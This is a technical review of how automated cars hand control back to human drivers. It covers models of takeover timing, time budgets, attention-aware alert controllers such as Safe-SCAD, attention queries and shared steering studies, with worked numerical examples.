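Goodridge, Billington and colleagues (2021), in *Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation*, contrast two accounts of how drivers decide to steer. In one, they act when the error reaches a fixed size. In the other, they act on its total over time. The two accounts make different predictions. Suppose the error grows at a steady rate *g* and there is no noise. A driver who waits for a fixed error *E* responds after *E/g*, so a failure that develops four times as slowly takes four times as long to catch. For a driver who accumulates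 the error up to a total *a*, the response time is:

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2a}{g}}$$

The driver now takes only twice as long to catch the slower failure, and acts when the error is half as large. Mole and colleagues saw this tendency in drivers, who responded to smaller errors when failures were gentler. They consider accumulation a possible explanation, but they described the response times statistically and did not test the mechanism.

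They also estimated that about 61 percent of the variation in the remaining margin was within the same person from one trial to the next, and 35 percent was between people. A car that had learned a driver's average response would therefore still be unable to predict the next one reliably. Listening for target letters at the same time reduced the average margin by about 0.1 seconds and made the initial steering correction about 12 percent weaker.

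These results are close to a best case, because every trial contained a failure and participants were watching for it. Even so, the model Mole and colleagues fitted predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures on real roads. For example, if the steering fails three seconds before the car would leave the lane, just as the driver starts a two-second glance at a phone, the driver has one second left after looking up.

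Designers can try to give the driver evidence of a failure before the car starts to drift. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) argues that failures in which the car doesn't ask the driver to take over are probably more common and more critical at Level 2, and examines displays of what the car perceives and plans to do. If the display doesn't show traffic cones ahead, an attentive driver can take over before the car reaches them, but the display doesn't help a driver who is watching neither it nor the road.

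### A time budget for the invented driver

The slow responses matter more than the average when a designer chooses a time budget. The invented driver from earlier is inattentive 20 percent of the time. Suppose that this driver's takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long slow tail. The median is 2.5 seconds when the driver is attentive and 5 seconds when the driver is inattentive, and the standard deviations of the logarithms are 0.4 and 0.5. The chance of missing a time budget of *B* seconds is:

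$$P(T > B) = 0.8\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\ln(B/2.5)}{0.4}\right) + 0.2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\ln(B/5)}{0.5}\right)$$

*Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. With a time budget of 10 seconds, the driver misses about 1.7 percent of requests, even though the average takeover time is only 3.3 seconds. Almost all of these misses happen when the driver is inattentive.

| Time budget | Missed if inattentive 20% of the time | Missed if inattentive 4.8% of the time |
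|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 s | 1.7% | 0.42% |
| 15 s | 0.28% | 0.07% |

The second column uses the driver's share of inattention when alerts worked on every lapse. With such alerts, a 7-second budget would perform about as well as a 10-second budget without them. At 120 km/h, the three-second difference is 100 metres of road that the car's sensors would not have to cover. A 15-second budget at that speed would require the car to recognise the roadworks from half a kilometre away.

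A small change to the slow tail of response times can make misses several times more common while barely changing the average. If the inattentive standard deviation is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the overall average rises only from 3.3 to 3.4 seconds, but misses at 15 seconds rise from 0.28 to 1.2 percent. Few experiments are large enough to detect such a difference. Many takeover studies have about 20 participants, and if all 20 respond in time in one trial each, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence.

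The lognormal curve also implies that everybody responds eventually. If one request in 200 reaches a driver who has fallen asleep and does not wake up, that adds about half a percentage point to the miss rate, however long the time budget is. With a 15-second budget, such drivers would account for most of the misses. Published averages leave out participants who never reacted, as Zhang and colleagues point out. This is one reason they warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

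### Fixed and adaptive budgets

Experimenters have most often given distracted drivers 7 seconds to resume control. Liang and colleagues list 11 studies whose recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, and conclude that no fixed time can suit every driver and situation. For example, one study they cite found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

They propose that the car should predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer:

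$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

The buffer covers errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre without rushing. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from ten of the studies. They infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

That inference is weak, because in eight of the 11 studies the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. The average buffer therefore depends partly on which budgets the experimenters chose to test. Liang and colleagues also cite a more direct test of buffers between 3 and 6 seconds, in which 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate.

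The buffer should probably grow with the predicted takeover time, as Liang and colleagues suggest. Takeover times vary more in conditions where people are slower to take over, so a buffer that is long enough for an attentive driver may be too short for one who is reading.

The prediction is also difficult. Liang and colleagues describe measures of visual attention as ready for use in cars, but when they compare possible inputs, they rate the evidence for these measures as only "emerging". Signs of physical readiness, such as hands on the wheel, have more support, but they would do little to distinguish a reader who needs 4 seconds from one who needs 12.

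With perfect detection of attention, an adaptive budget could reduce the share of requests that the invented driver misses. Suppose the car detects the roadworks 15 seconds ahead. If the driver is inattentive at that point, the car issues the request immediately. Otherwise, it waits until a lapse begins or only 7 seconds remain. The budget then averages about 9 seconds, and the driver misses about 1.4 percent of requests, compared with about 2.5 percent under a fixed 9-second budget.

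However, a car that always issued the request 15 seconds ahead would do better than either, at 0.28 percent. Delaying the request makes sense only if a long time budget itself causes some harm.

Liang and colleagues believe that outcomes improve as the time budget, meaning the time allowed for a driver to resume control, grows beyond the time the driver takes, but decline once the budget is unnecessarily long. Drivers given too much time may become less alert, find the handover tedious or mistake an early request for a false alarm.

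The rising half of this curve is well supported, since drivers given very little time tended to brake or steer harshly across many experiments. The falling half is much less certain. Liang and colleagues call the relationship qualitative and ask for experiments to measure it. Their "outcome" combines safety with comfort and efficiency, and they expect safety to stay high beyond the peak, so the decline may largely be in comfort and efficiency.

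The individual studies also provide little evidence for the falling half. The warning about false alarms comes from an experiment that compared budgets of 4 and 7 seconds, neither of which is long. Only one of the 11 listed studies tested budgets beyond 15 seconds. It went up to 60 and settled on 10 as a compromise between safety and efficiency. In another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. These studies don't establish that longer budgets cause more crashes. An early request may still have a practical drawback, because the car has less information about a hazard that is further away and will sometimes request a takeover that turns out to be unnecessary.

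That drawback largely disappears when the end of the automated stretch is known well in advance. *When there is no rush to take over* studies motorway exits, where the car can issue the takeover request in several stages and drivers can resume control at their own pace.

Sleeping drivers need more time to resume control. In the simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, participants lay back at 45 degrees and were sometimes allowed to sleep. When they had to take over, the car raised the seat, displayed a message and told them that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A warning tone sounded every five seconds and became continuous after 25 seconds. At 30 seconds, the car came to a stop.

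## Controllers that plan alerts, speed and handover around inattention

A time budget matters only once the car requests a takeover. Before then, a program called a controller chooses whether to wait, sound an alert, ask the driver a question, slow down, request a takeover or stop. It has to choose without knowing for certain whether the driver is attentive.

Every option has a drawback. Alerts and questions are a nuisance, slowing down delays the journey, and waiting risks the driver being inattentive when a takeover request comes. Stopping in a motorway lane causes delay and is dangerous.

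### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an alert always rouses the driver but carries a nuisance penalty of 3 units, while leaving an inattentive driver alone carries a risk penalty of 10 units. An alert is worthwhile if the probability of inattention is above 30 percent. The hypothetical driver from earlier is inattentive 20 percent of the time, so the car should leave this driver alone, with an expected penalty of 2 units.

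The car could also ask a question first. In the earlier example, the driver stayed silent four times in ten, which raised the probability of inattention from 20 to 40 percent. An answer lowered it to about 7 percent. The car then alerts only a driver who stays silent, and the expected cost falls to:

$$0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 0.067 \times 10 \approx 1.6$$

The question saves 0.4 units, so it is worth asking only if it annoys the driver less than about an eighth as much as an alert. If the probability of inattention starts below 14 percent or above 60 percent, the car does the same thing next whether or not the driver answers, so a question helps only if it rouses the driver.

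This calculation covers only one step. A real controller has to plan further ahead, because an alert now changes how attentive the driver is at the next decision and perhaps how the driver responds to the next alert.

### Safe-SCAD's controller

Safe-SCAD, a project at the University of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of York, built a controller that plans over a whole journey. Calinescu and colleagues designed it for cars that keep their lane on a motorway at up to 60 km/h and can stop themselves if the driver does not respond. It works in a repeating loop:

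1. Sensors record the driver's eye movements, pulse and sweating, along with the car's speed, steering and lane position.
2. DeepTake, the neural network described earlier, predicts whether the driver would respond to a takeover request, how quickly and how well.
3. Fixed rules convert the predictions into one of three levels: attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A driver who would not respond counts as inattentive. For the others, the level depends on the predicted time and quality and on the car's speed, so a driver who is attentive at 30 km/h may be only semi-attentive at 60.
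4. The controller chooses which alerts to use and how fast to drive.
5. The car carries out the choice.

The researchers also planned a precaution for step 3. Before the car goes on sale, engineers can identify the ranges of sensor readings within which a small change would not alter DeepTake's prediction. If the current readings fall outside those ranges, the rules lower the driver's level.

In the paper's example, the controller has two alerts, each on or off, and two speeds, giving eight possible settings. It runs whenever the driver's attention level changes. While the driver is less than fully attentive, a timer also runs it at intervals so that it can try another setting if the last one did not work. When the driver is attentive, it always switches off the alerts and returns to normal speed.

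Otherwise, its choice depends on the driver's level (semi-attentive or inattentive) and on which of the eight settings is already in use. That makes 16 situations with eight options in each, so the number of possible controllers is:

$$8^{16} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{14}$$

One of these 281 trillion controllers might respond to an inattentive driver with a chime, add a vibration if the driver is still inattentive when the timer runs out, and then slow down. Another might slow down at once and never use the chime.

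### Searching for the best trade-offs

To compare controllers, Calinescu and colleagues model driver, car and controller together as a continuous-time Markov chain, which is the earlier two-state model with more states. Three attention levels, eight settings and a controller that is either running or idle give 48 states. A probabilistic model checker, a program of the kind that Sadigh and colleagues used, then calculates the nuisance, progress and risk that each controller would accumulate on average over a four-hour drive. For nuisance, the total is:

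$$E\left[\int_0^{T} n(a_t)\,dt\right]$$

Here *a*ₜ is the set of alerts in use at time *t*, *n* is how annoying that set is, and *T* is the length of the drive. Progress depends on speed in the same way, and risk depends on speed and attention together.

The example of the invented driver shows why no single controller is best. This driver is attentive for a minute on average and then inattentive for 15 seconds. An alert ends a lapse after 3 seconds on average.

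| Controller | Inattentive time in four hours | Alerts in four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Never gives an alert | 48 minutes | 0 |
| Gives an alert 5 seconds into a lapse | 23 minutes | 155 |
| Gives an alert at once | 11 minutes | 229 |

Of any two controllers in this set, one has fewer alerts and the other has fewer inattentive minutes. Such a set is called Pareto-optimal. A controller with 160 alerts and 30 inattentive minutes would not belong to it, because the middle controller does better on both.

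Safe-SCAD's controller could not follow the middle policy exactly, because it does not track how long a lapse has lasted. If it leaves the alerts off the first time, the situation is the same when the timer runs out, so it leaves them off again. To delay a chime, it would first have to change something else, such as the speed.

There were too many controllers, 281 trillion, to check one at a time, so Calinescu and colleagues used EvoChecker, which starts with a group of controllers, keeps the better ones, and combines and alters them over many rounds. Set to 7,000 controllers and 1,000 rounds, it finished in 98.58 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. Even 7,000 new controllers in every round would total only seven million, or one in 40 million of all the controllers, so the result is an approximation of the best set. The model checker calculates the nuisance, progress and risk of each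 controller it examines, but does not prove that no better one exists.

### Which rates are known

The controller's own rates are easy to calculate from the time its code takes to run. If the code takes half a second, the rate is two per second.

The driver's rates are much harder to obtain, because they depend on how long people take to move between attention levels under each combination of alerts and speed. Calinescu and colleagues report no measurements of these rates, so the paper's four-hour totals are based on assumed driver behaviour. They suggest estimating the rates from published studies, experiments or recordings from cars in use, but note that earlier experiments contain little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive.

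Measuring the rates for a real driver would take a lot of driving. The example needs up to 34 of them: two for an attentive driver, whose alerts are off, and four for each of the eight settings when the driver is less than attentive. Estimating one rate to within 20 percent takes about 100 observed changes of attention, so estimating all 34 would take roughly 3,400, including many under settings that a sensible controller would rarely use.

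One advantage of recordings from cars in use would be that a car could learn an individual driver's rates and search for a new controller when those rates change, as Calinescu and colleagues suggest. The search takes under two minutes, so this seems practical, at least for a model this small.

### When the detector is wrong

Pant and colleagues point out that the 2021 model also treats the driver's attention level as known. If the car completely misses one in ten of the invented driver's lapses and alerts the driver to the rest, the average lapse lasts 4.2 seconds instead of 3, and the driver is inattentive 6.5 percent of the time instead of 4.8.

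The Safe-SCAD team later found ways to quantify the uncertainty in the neural network's predictions and account for it when designing the controller, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*. The finished prototype also checks the network while the car is driving, and uses both the prediction and the result of the check to choose alerts.

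Accounting for the predictor's error rates improves a controller, because it can then be more cautious when a prediction is doubtful. But those error rates must hold for the person in the car, and DeepTake's published accuracy may not hold for new drivers.

### Asking questions in a web game

Pant and colleagues collected data on how people respond to a car's questions. In their scenario, the car keeps driving and hands over only the task of identifying an object its software cannot recognise, such as a partly hidden stop sign. The car can also ask about an object it has already recognised, to check or increase the driver's attention. The study calls this an attention query.

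The pandemic ruled out laboratory work, so the researchers built a ten-minute web game. Of the 56 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 39 provided usable data. The paper also gives this number as 40, which fits its statistics better. Players watched from above as a car drove along a straight road, where a new object appeared every ten seconds. When the car prompted them about an object, they had four seconds to press the right key. In alternate stretches of two and a half minutes, they also had to solve sums such as 67 − 59, with five seconds for each.

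The objects came in sets of three, and the car always needed help with the last. In a third of the sets, it also asked about the second object, ten seconds earlier. In another third, it also asked about the first object, 20 seconds earlier, and in the rest it asked about neither. All these questions looked the same to the players.

The sums distracted people. Average response time rose from 1.81 to 2.17 seconds, and the share of correct answers fell from 96.6 to 89.4 percent.

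While players were doing sums, a question asked 10 seconds earlier cut their response time by 7 percent, from 2.172 to 2.018 seconds. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and would remain significant after correcting for the researchers' six comparisons. A question asked 20 seconds earlier made no significant difference, and neither did earlier questions when players had no sums to do.

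Earlier questions did not significantly increase the share of correct answers. Pant and colleagues think the game limited the effect by allowing only one question every ten seconds.

The gain of 154 milliseconds, in which a car at 60 km/h covers 2.6 metres, is small next to takeover times of several seconds. It also may not reflect attention to the road, because a player who has just labelled one object still has a hand near the keys and remembers which key is which. A driver who answers a question and then has to steer would not have that advantage.

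People seem willing to put up with the questions, at least in principle. In an online survey, 45 of 56 respondents said they would like their car to ask non-critical questions if this helped them respond faster and more accurately when it mattered. Their approval was conditional on both benefits, but the game provides evidence only for faster responses.

### From the game to a simulated driver

Pant and colleagues also report that well-chosen questions increase correct answers by about 5.5 percent. This figure comes from a simulation, not from the players.

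They used the game data to fit a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a hidden Markov model with actions and rewards. The simulated driver is either attentive or inattentive. The model splits each four-second question into three steps. At each step the driver may answer correctly, answer wrongly or stay silent, with probabilities that depend on attention. A question can also change the driver's attention. As before, the car must infer the driver's state from answers and silences.

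The researchers then had a program work out when the car should ask. It earned up to one point for each correct answer that the car needed, with less for later answers. Each attention query cost 0.01 points, but a correct reply to it earned 0.01, so a question that the driver got right was free. They compared this learned policy with three simpler ones in 100 simulated runs:

| When the car asks attention queries | Needed answers that were correct | Average response, in steps | Attention queries per needed answer |
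|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 92.8% | 1.57 | 0 |
| At random | 95.4% | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| When inattention is more likely than attention | 95.9% | 1.54 | 2.90 |
| Learned policy | 98.2% | 1.56 | 0.83 |

The learned policy gets the most correct answers and asks fewer questions than the other two policies that ask them. This is a good argument for planning questions instead of asking whenever the driver seems inattentive.

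But the simulated driver reverses the pattern in the human data. After a question, the players answered faster but no more accurately, whereas the simulated driver answers more accurately but only 0.01 steps (about 13 milliseconds) faster.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the simulated car could ask questions at times when the game could not. Still, the researchers started fitting the model from probabilities that already assumed a question would raise attention, and their algorithm can stay close to a poor starting point. The evidence that the model fits is also weak, since it made a sample of 250 time steps only 4.6 times as likely as the best of ten models with random parameters did.

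The model also leaves out alarm fatigue, as Pant and colleagues acknowledge, so in the model the hundredth question works as well as the first. They tested the learned policy with a car that needed help more or less often than expected, but did not change how the driver responded. The policy lost at most about 5 percent of its reward. They planned a further experiment in which the policies would question real people.

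### Waiting for an answer while the car moves

In the web game, the car could safely wait for an answer. A car approaching roadworks keeps moving while the driver thinks, and Feng argues that its safety limits have to hold during the exchange, not only after the driver answers.

This sets a limit on how long the car can go on asking. If the obstacle is *d* metres away, the car is travelling at speed *v* and it can brake gently at rate *b*, the time left before it has to begin stopping is:

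$$t = \frac{d - v^2/(2b)}{v}$$

At 60 km/h, with cones 200 metres ahead and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the car has 7.8 seconds before it must start braking to stop in time. That is enough for one question with a four-second deadline, but not quite enough for two. A car already travelling at 40 km/h has 15.2 seconds, enough for three. A program that chose questions without accounting for the speed, or chose the speed without accounting for a pending question, would misjudge whether there was time for an answer.

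Feng therefore wants designers to plan the conversation and the driving together. The plan should state what the car will do if the driver's answer is ambiguous or never comes, and should include the option to stop asking. The car's messages also restrict what it can do next. Telling the driver "you can continue reading" commits the car to driving for a while, and a takeover request two seconds later would contradict that message.

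Feng proposes comparing joint planning with designing conversation and driving separately, using the same sensors and available time for both. Until someone runs that comparison, the advantage of joint planning is plausible but unmeasured.

### Planning the handover before it is needed

A car has more time to prepare the driver if it can predict the handover. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a planner that checks for problems further along the route. The planner uses a simplified model of the world that contains facts, such as the car's position and speed, and actions, such as changing lanes.

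The planner simulates where the car's current decisions would lead. A second program compares the predicted situations with formal descriptions of dangerous ones and rates how critical the route is. If the car is heading for a situation it cannot handle reliably, the planner looks for another course of action. In the roadworks example, moving to the open lane early might make the handover unnecessary. If the handover is unavoidable, the car can request it sooner and explain why in a short sentence.

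Wiehr and colleagues outline a simulator study to test this, in which drivers reach roadworks while busy with another task. They would compare a plain beep, a beep after an earlier spoken request, a beep followed by an explanation, and a combination of request and explanation. The planned measurements include mental workload and trust. The paper has no results, so it does not show that the earlier request helps.

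Planning ahead works only for hazards that the model contains, such as roadworks on a digital map, and not for a load that has just fallen from a lorry. The planner also has to predict traffic, and the further ahead it predicts, the more often it will prepare the driver for a situation that never arises.

### Operators who tire

Workload and fatigue change more slowly than attention, but a controller can plan around them in the same way. Feng, Wiltsche, Humphrey and Topcu did this for drone operators in *Controller synthesis for autonomous systems interacting with human operators* (2015) and *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016). "Synthesis" means that a program derives the controller from a model and a set of requirements, so nobody has to write its rules by hand.

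In an invented example, a drone has to photograph three places, and its operator has to interpret each photograph before the drone flies on. A fresh operator misreads 5 percent of photographs and a tired one 20 percent. After each photograph, a fresh operator has a 50 percent chance of becoming tired. The drone can circle for five minutes, which is enough rest to make a tired operator fresh again.

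| Plan | Average delay | Average number of misread photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Never circle | 0 minutes | 0.34 |
| Always circle before the third photograph | 5 minutes | 0.23 |
| Circle whenever the operator is tired | 5 minutes | 0.15 |

The last two plans take the same time on average, but the one that responds to the operator's condition avoids a third of the remaining errors. That plan depends on knowing when the operator is tired, and it would lose some of its advantage if the drone had to infer this from slow replies.

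Designers also have to decide how to represent what they do not know about the operator. If they have data on how often a tired operator makes mistakes, they can use a probability. If they do not know which route an operator will choose, they can treat the choice as an opponent's move and look for a controller that performs well whichever route is chosen. This controller is safer but often slower, because it guards against an operator who is trying to make the mission fail, and real operators seldom are.

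### Monitoring predictions on the move

A controller designed in advance relies on average behaviour. A predictive monitor adds a check during operation by forecasting the next few seconds and testing whether the forecast breaks a safety rule. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2025) combine such a monitor with control in *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*. Feng lists their approach among the methods that could link uncertain predictions about people to the actions a vehicle can still take.

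A quantitative monitor returns a margin instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose the rule is that the driver must be in control at least 2 seconds before the car reaches the cones. The cones are 10 seconds away, and the car predicts that the driver will need between 4 and 9 seconds. The margin is then:

$$10 - 2 - [4, 9] = [-1, 4] \text{ seconds}$$

The driver will probably take over in time, but the margin could be negative, so the rule may be broken. If the car slows enough to reach the cones in 13 seconds, the margin becomes 2 to 7 seconds. A monitor that used only the midpoint of 6.5 seconds would have calculated a margin of 1.5 seconds and would not have slowed the car.

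This works only if the range reflects the real uncertainty. Hwang's ranges for takeover time, for example, were much too narrow for drivers who looked at the road first. A monitor that used those ranges would often report a safe margin when there was none. Making every range wider would fix this, but the car would then slow down for drivers who are able to take over.

### What a formal guarantee covers

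The Centre for Assuring Autonomy writes that Safe-SCAD's method provides "formal guarantees" that a system meets key safety and performance requirements. Such a guarantee is a proof about a model. For the invented driver, a model checker can prove that immediate alerts reduce inattention to exactly 1/21 of the time, or 4.8 percent. If a real driver takes 6 seconds to respond to an alert instead of 3, the true figure is 9.1 percent, because the proof is correct for the model but the model does not match that driver.

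The model's structure can be wrong, as well as its numbers. The controller that always alerts immediately gives 229 alerts in four hours, about one a minute, and the model assumes that the last alert works as well as the first. Results for seat vibrations in the AttenD trial suggest that real drivers may not respond even to the early alerts. If a driver never responded, lapses would last the full 15 seconds, so the controller would give 192 alerts in four hours and leave inattention at 20 percent.

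Proofs are still useful because a model checker covers every sequence of events in the model, including rare ones that road tests may never produce, such as a driver becoming inattentive again just as the controller is switching off its alerts. Calinescu and colleagues consider this an improvement on an industry standard that recommends testing alone for such systems. A proof can also expose a faulty controller before anybody drives with it. However, a proof cannot show whether people behave like the model, so designers need data from people to check this.

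### Robust controllers and the emergency stop

One reply to this problem is robust synthesis, which looks for a controller that performs acceptably across a range of possible drivers. Suppose a designer has to choose between two alerts for the invented driver. The chime seems better, but the evidence for it is weaker:

| Alert | Best estimate of lapse length | Inattentive time | Longest plausible lapse length | Inattentive time |
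|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chime | 3 s | 4.8% | 10 s | 14.3% |
| Vibration | 4 s | 6.3% | 5 s | 7.7% |

The chime performs slightly better if the best estimates are right, but the vibration has a much better worst case, so robust synthesis selects the vibration. Wide uncertainty ranges can make a controller so cautious that drivers turn it off. They also do not help if the model leaves out a behaviour entirely, such as an alert ceasing to work after an hour.

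Calinescu and colleagues left robust synthesis for later work and rely for now on the minimum-risk manoeuvre. They consider DeepTake's accuracy sufficient because the car can always keep itself safe, if necessary by stopping. The controller's purpose is then to make stops rarer and the journey quicker.

This is a stronger safety argument, since the car can stop whether or not anyone has modelled the driver correctly. But the driver model still determines how often the car has to stop. A British consultation document proposed allowing an inattentive driver 15 seconds to recover before the manoeuvre begins. If every lapse longer than that ended in a stop, the invented driver would cause about 71 stops in four hours without alerts. Alerts that ended a lapse after an average of 3 seconds would reduce this to one or two stops, and alerts that took an average of 6 seconds would reduce it to about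 18.

An error of three seconds in one assumed average would therefore turn a tolerable car into one that keeps stopping on the motorway. Stopping is also risky, and Calinescu and colleagues include that risk when they define the problem. However, none of the 48 states in their Markov chain is a stop, so the simulated journey continues through lapses that would have ended a real one.

The two replies work well together at Levels 3 and 4, where robust synthesis can keep stops rare and the manoeuvre can handle drivers whose behaviour the model predicts wrongly. Calinescu and colleagues also hope to extend their method to Level 2, but a Level 2 car may not detect its own failure and so may never begin a stop. The safety argument would then have to rest on the driver model.

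## Transferring control gradually through shared steering

A handover can be gradual. The car can keep steering while the driver starts to steer, and reduce its share as the driver recovers. If the driver's first movement is clumsy, the automation can still correct it.

### Two ways to share the steering

The simplest method takes a weighted average of two commands:

$$u = a\,u_{\text{machine}} + (1-a)\,u_{\text{human}}$$

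Here *u* is the command that reaches the road wheels, and *a* is the automation's share of control, from 1 (automation alone) to 0 (driver alone). If the driver steers 10 degrees to the left while the automation steers straight ahead, a share of 0.7 gives a command of 3 degrees to the left. Some papers, including the review of shared control by Wang and colleagues, assign the first weight to the driver, so 1 means driver alone and 0 means automation alone.

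Blending the driver's steering with the automation's requires a computer between the steering wheel and the road wheels. For example, when the driver turns the steering wheel by 10 degrees, the car responds as if it had been turned by 3. The driver notices the automation's contribution only from how the car moves.

In haptic control, the driver and a motor turn the steering wheel together, and the car follows the wheel's angle. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compares this to two people moving a piece of furniture. The driver can override the motor by tightening their grip and tensing their arms, or relax and let it steer.

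A rough mechanical model treats the motor and the driver's arms as two springs with stiffness *k*ₘ and *k*ₕ, each pulling the wheel toward its own target angle:

$$\theta = \frac{k_m\,\theta_m + k_h\,\theta_h}{k_m + k_h}$$

If we ignore the wheel's inertia and the tyre forces, this is the blending rule again, with *a* = *k*ₘ/(*k*ₘ + *k*ₕ). But here the driver can change the motor's share directly by tensing their arms. If the motor is twice as stiff as the driver's relaxed arms, its share is two thirds. If the driver's arms then become six times as stiff, the motor's share falls to a quarter.

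### A sudden return to the wheel

Suppose a car uses blending to hand over the steering in five seconds, with *a* falling steadily from 1 to 0. One second in, a driver who has been reading looks up, thinks a lorry in the next lane is about to hit them and jerks the wheel. Without blending, this would accelerate the car sideways at 3 metres per second squared and move it 1.5 metres in a second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it would leave the lane. With blending, if the automation steers straight ahead and the car responds in proportion to the blended command, the car moves only 0.4 metres in that second.

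If the driver looks up three seconds later and makes the same movement, the automation's share is down to 0.2. The car moves 1.3 metres and leaves the lane. A fixed schedule therefore gives the least protection to drivers who return late, who may also be the least prepared.

The car could instead start the transfer when the driver first steers, but then the takeover time and the transfer must both fit into the time budget. With the takeover times assumed earlier for the invented driver, the takeover time plus a five-second transfer would exceed a 10-second budget in about 13 percent of requests.

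Blending also weakens the driver's steering when it is correct. If the lorry really is moving over and the automation has missed it, the driver may need the full 1.5 metres.

### Making the share depend on the driver

Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, compared six ways of transferring control, including a sudden switch, a steady decline, an S-shaped decline and equal shares throughout. In the adaptive method they propose, the automation's share depends on how far the car is from its planned path:

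$$a = \min(0.5 + k_1\,\varepsilon_y + k_2\,\varepsilon_\psi,\; 1)$$

Here *ε*_y and *ε*_ψ are the sizes of the car's errors in sideways position and direction, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are weights. A driver who is exactly on the path has half the control, and the automation takes back more as the car strays.

Shehmar and colleagues model the driver and the automation as players in a game, each with a penalty for straying from the path and another for steering effort. They use the share to weight each player's penalty for straying, not to average steering commands, so the automation steers less as its share falls. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could reduce its penalty by changing only its own steering.

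The simulations covered lane changes at 120 km/h and used driver models fitted to ten people. In a double lane change, equal sharing reduced a combined error score by 10.6 percent compared with a sudden switch, and the adaptive method reduced it further. However, the score includes the driver's own steering, which favours any method in which the automation keeps helping. The adaptive method also ends abruptly, because the automation's share stays at half or more until the transfer is over and then drops to zero.

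More seriously, the method treats any departure from the planned path as an error. A driver swerving round an object that the automation had not detected would lose control to the automation as the swerve grew. The simulations could not show this because the driver and the automation were following the same path.

A share based on estimated attention can respond before the car strays. Suppose a designer sets the share to *a* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, where *p* is the probability that the driver is inattentive. For the invented driver, who is inattentive 20 percent of the time, the share is 0.32. In the earlier question example, two seconds of silence raised *p* to 62 percent, which would raise the share to 0.57. Wang and colleagues' review describes systems by Sentouh and colleagues that convert signs of distraction or drowsiness into a smoothly changing share.

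Other designs help most when the driver is doing too little or is overloaded. If *x* is the driver's activity on a scale from 0 to 1, one such U-shaped rule is:

$$a = 0.2 + 0.6\,(2x - 1)^2$$

The automation's share of control is 0.8 when the driver is barely steering or steering frantically, and 0.2 when the driver's steering activity is in between. The review cites Nguyen and colleagues, who used a similar U-shaped function to scale the motor's assistance.

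But a driver steering against faulty automation also steers hard, so this rule would increase the resistance for that driver too. A motor that resists less when the driver grips firmly suits a driver who has spotted a real danger, but it leaves a startled driver with most of the control. The car can't distinguish these two drivers by their steering activity or grip.

### Equal shares in an emergency

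Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested a simple form of blending with 32 drivers in a simulator. After a takeover request, the driver and the automation each had a fixed half share of the steering and pedals, so the automation's share did not fade as the driver recovered. The automation replayed an experienced driver's recorded inputs from the moment that best matched the current situation.

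Participants monitored the car as it followed another vehicle along a misty urban road. In the ordinary scenario, the automation failed and requested a takeover, and the vehicle ahead braked hard one second later. In the urgent scenario, the request and the braking came at the same time. Each person did five drives, each with two takeover requests. The researchers compared shared control with a complete handover.

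Shared control significantly increased the shortest time to collision in both scenarios (*p* = 0.024 and 0.044). Two other measures, based on how long and how far time to collision stayed below a danger threshold, did not change significantly. Drivers generally braked later with shared control, possibly because they were relying on the automation's help.

Shared control made drivers' results more alike in the ordinary scenario but more varied in the urgent one. The shortest time to collision improved by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 drivers, changed by less than that for five and got worse for one. Several drivers crashed with shared control in urgent cases. Most of them were presumably among the five whose times changed little, which would mean they had also come very close to crashing without it.

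The driver who did worse reacted sooner with shared control but slowed down less effectively, and reported a much higher workload. Zhou and colleagues blame mental overload and recommend training, but one driver is too few to establish this. The blending itself may explain the less effective slowing, because if a driver brakes as hard as possible and the replayed expert does not brake, the car receives only half the braking command.

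All the participants were supposed to be watching the road, so the experiment doesn't show how well shared steering works for a driver who has been reading.

### Experiments with distracted drivers

Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior*, varied drivers' attention directly. In a University of Tokyo simulator, 18 people made double lane changes at 50 km/h. In half of the conditions they also had to add up numbers they heard every three seconds. They steered alone, with a fixed level of haptic guidance, or with adaptive guidance that weakened as they gripped the wheel more tightly. An armband measured their grip from muscle activity.

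The table shows how far the car was from the centre of the lane after the first lane change:

| Steering | Attentive | Distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 43 cm | 43 cm |
| Fixed guidance | 35 cm | 36 cm |
| Adaptive guidance | 37 cm | 32 cm |

Guidance helped, but the experiment found no significant evidence that it helped distracted drivers more than attentive ones. After the second lane change, distracted drivers were further off centre, and guidance made no significant difference. Distraction raised average workload from about 42 to 69 on a 100-point scale. Guidance did not significantly reduce workload overall, although the paper's summary says adaptive guidance lowered it.

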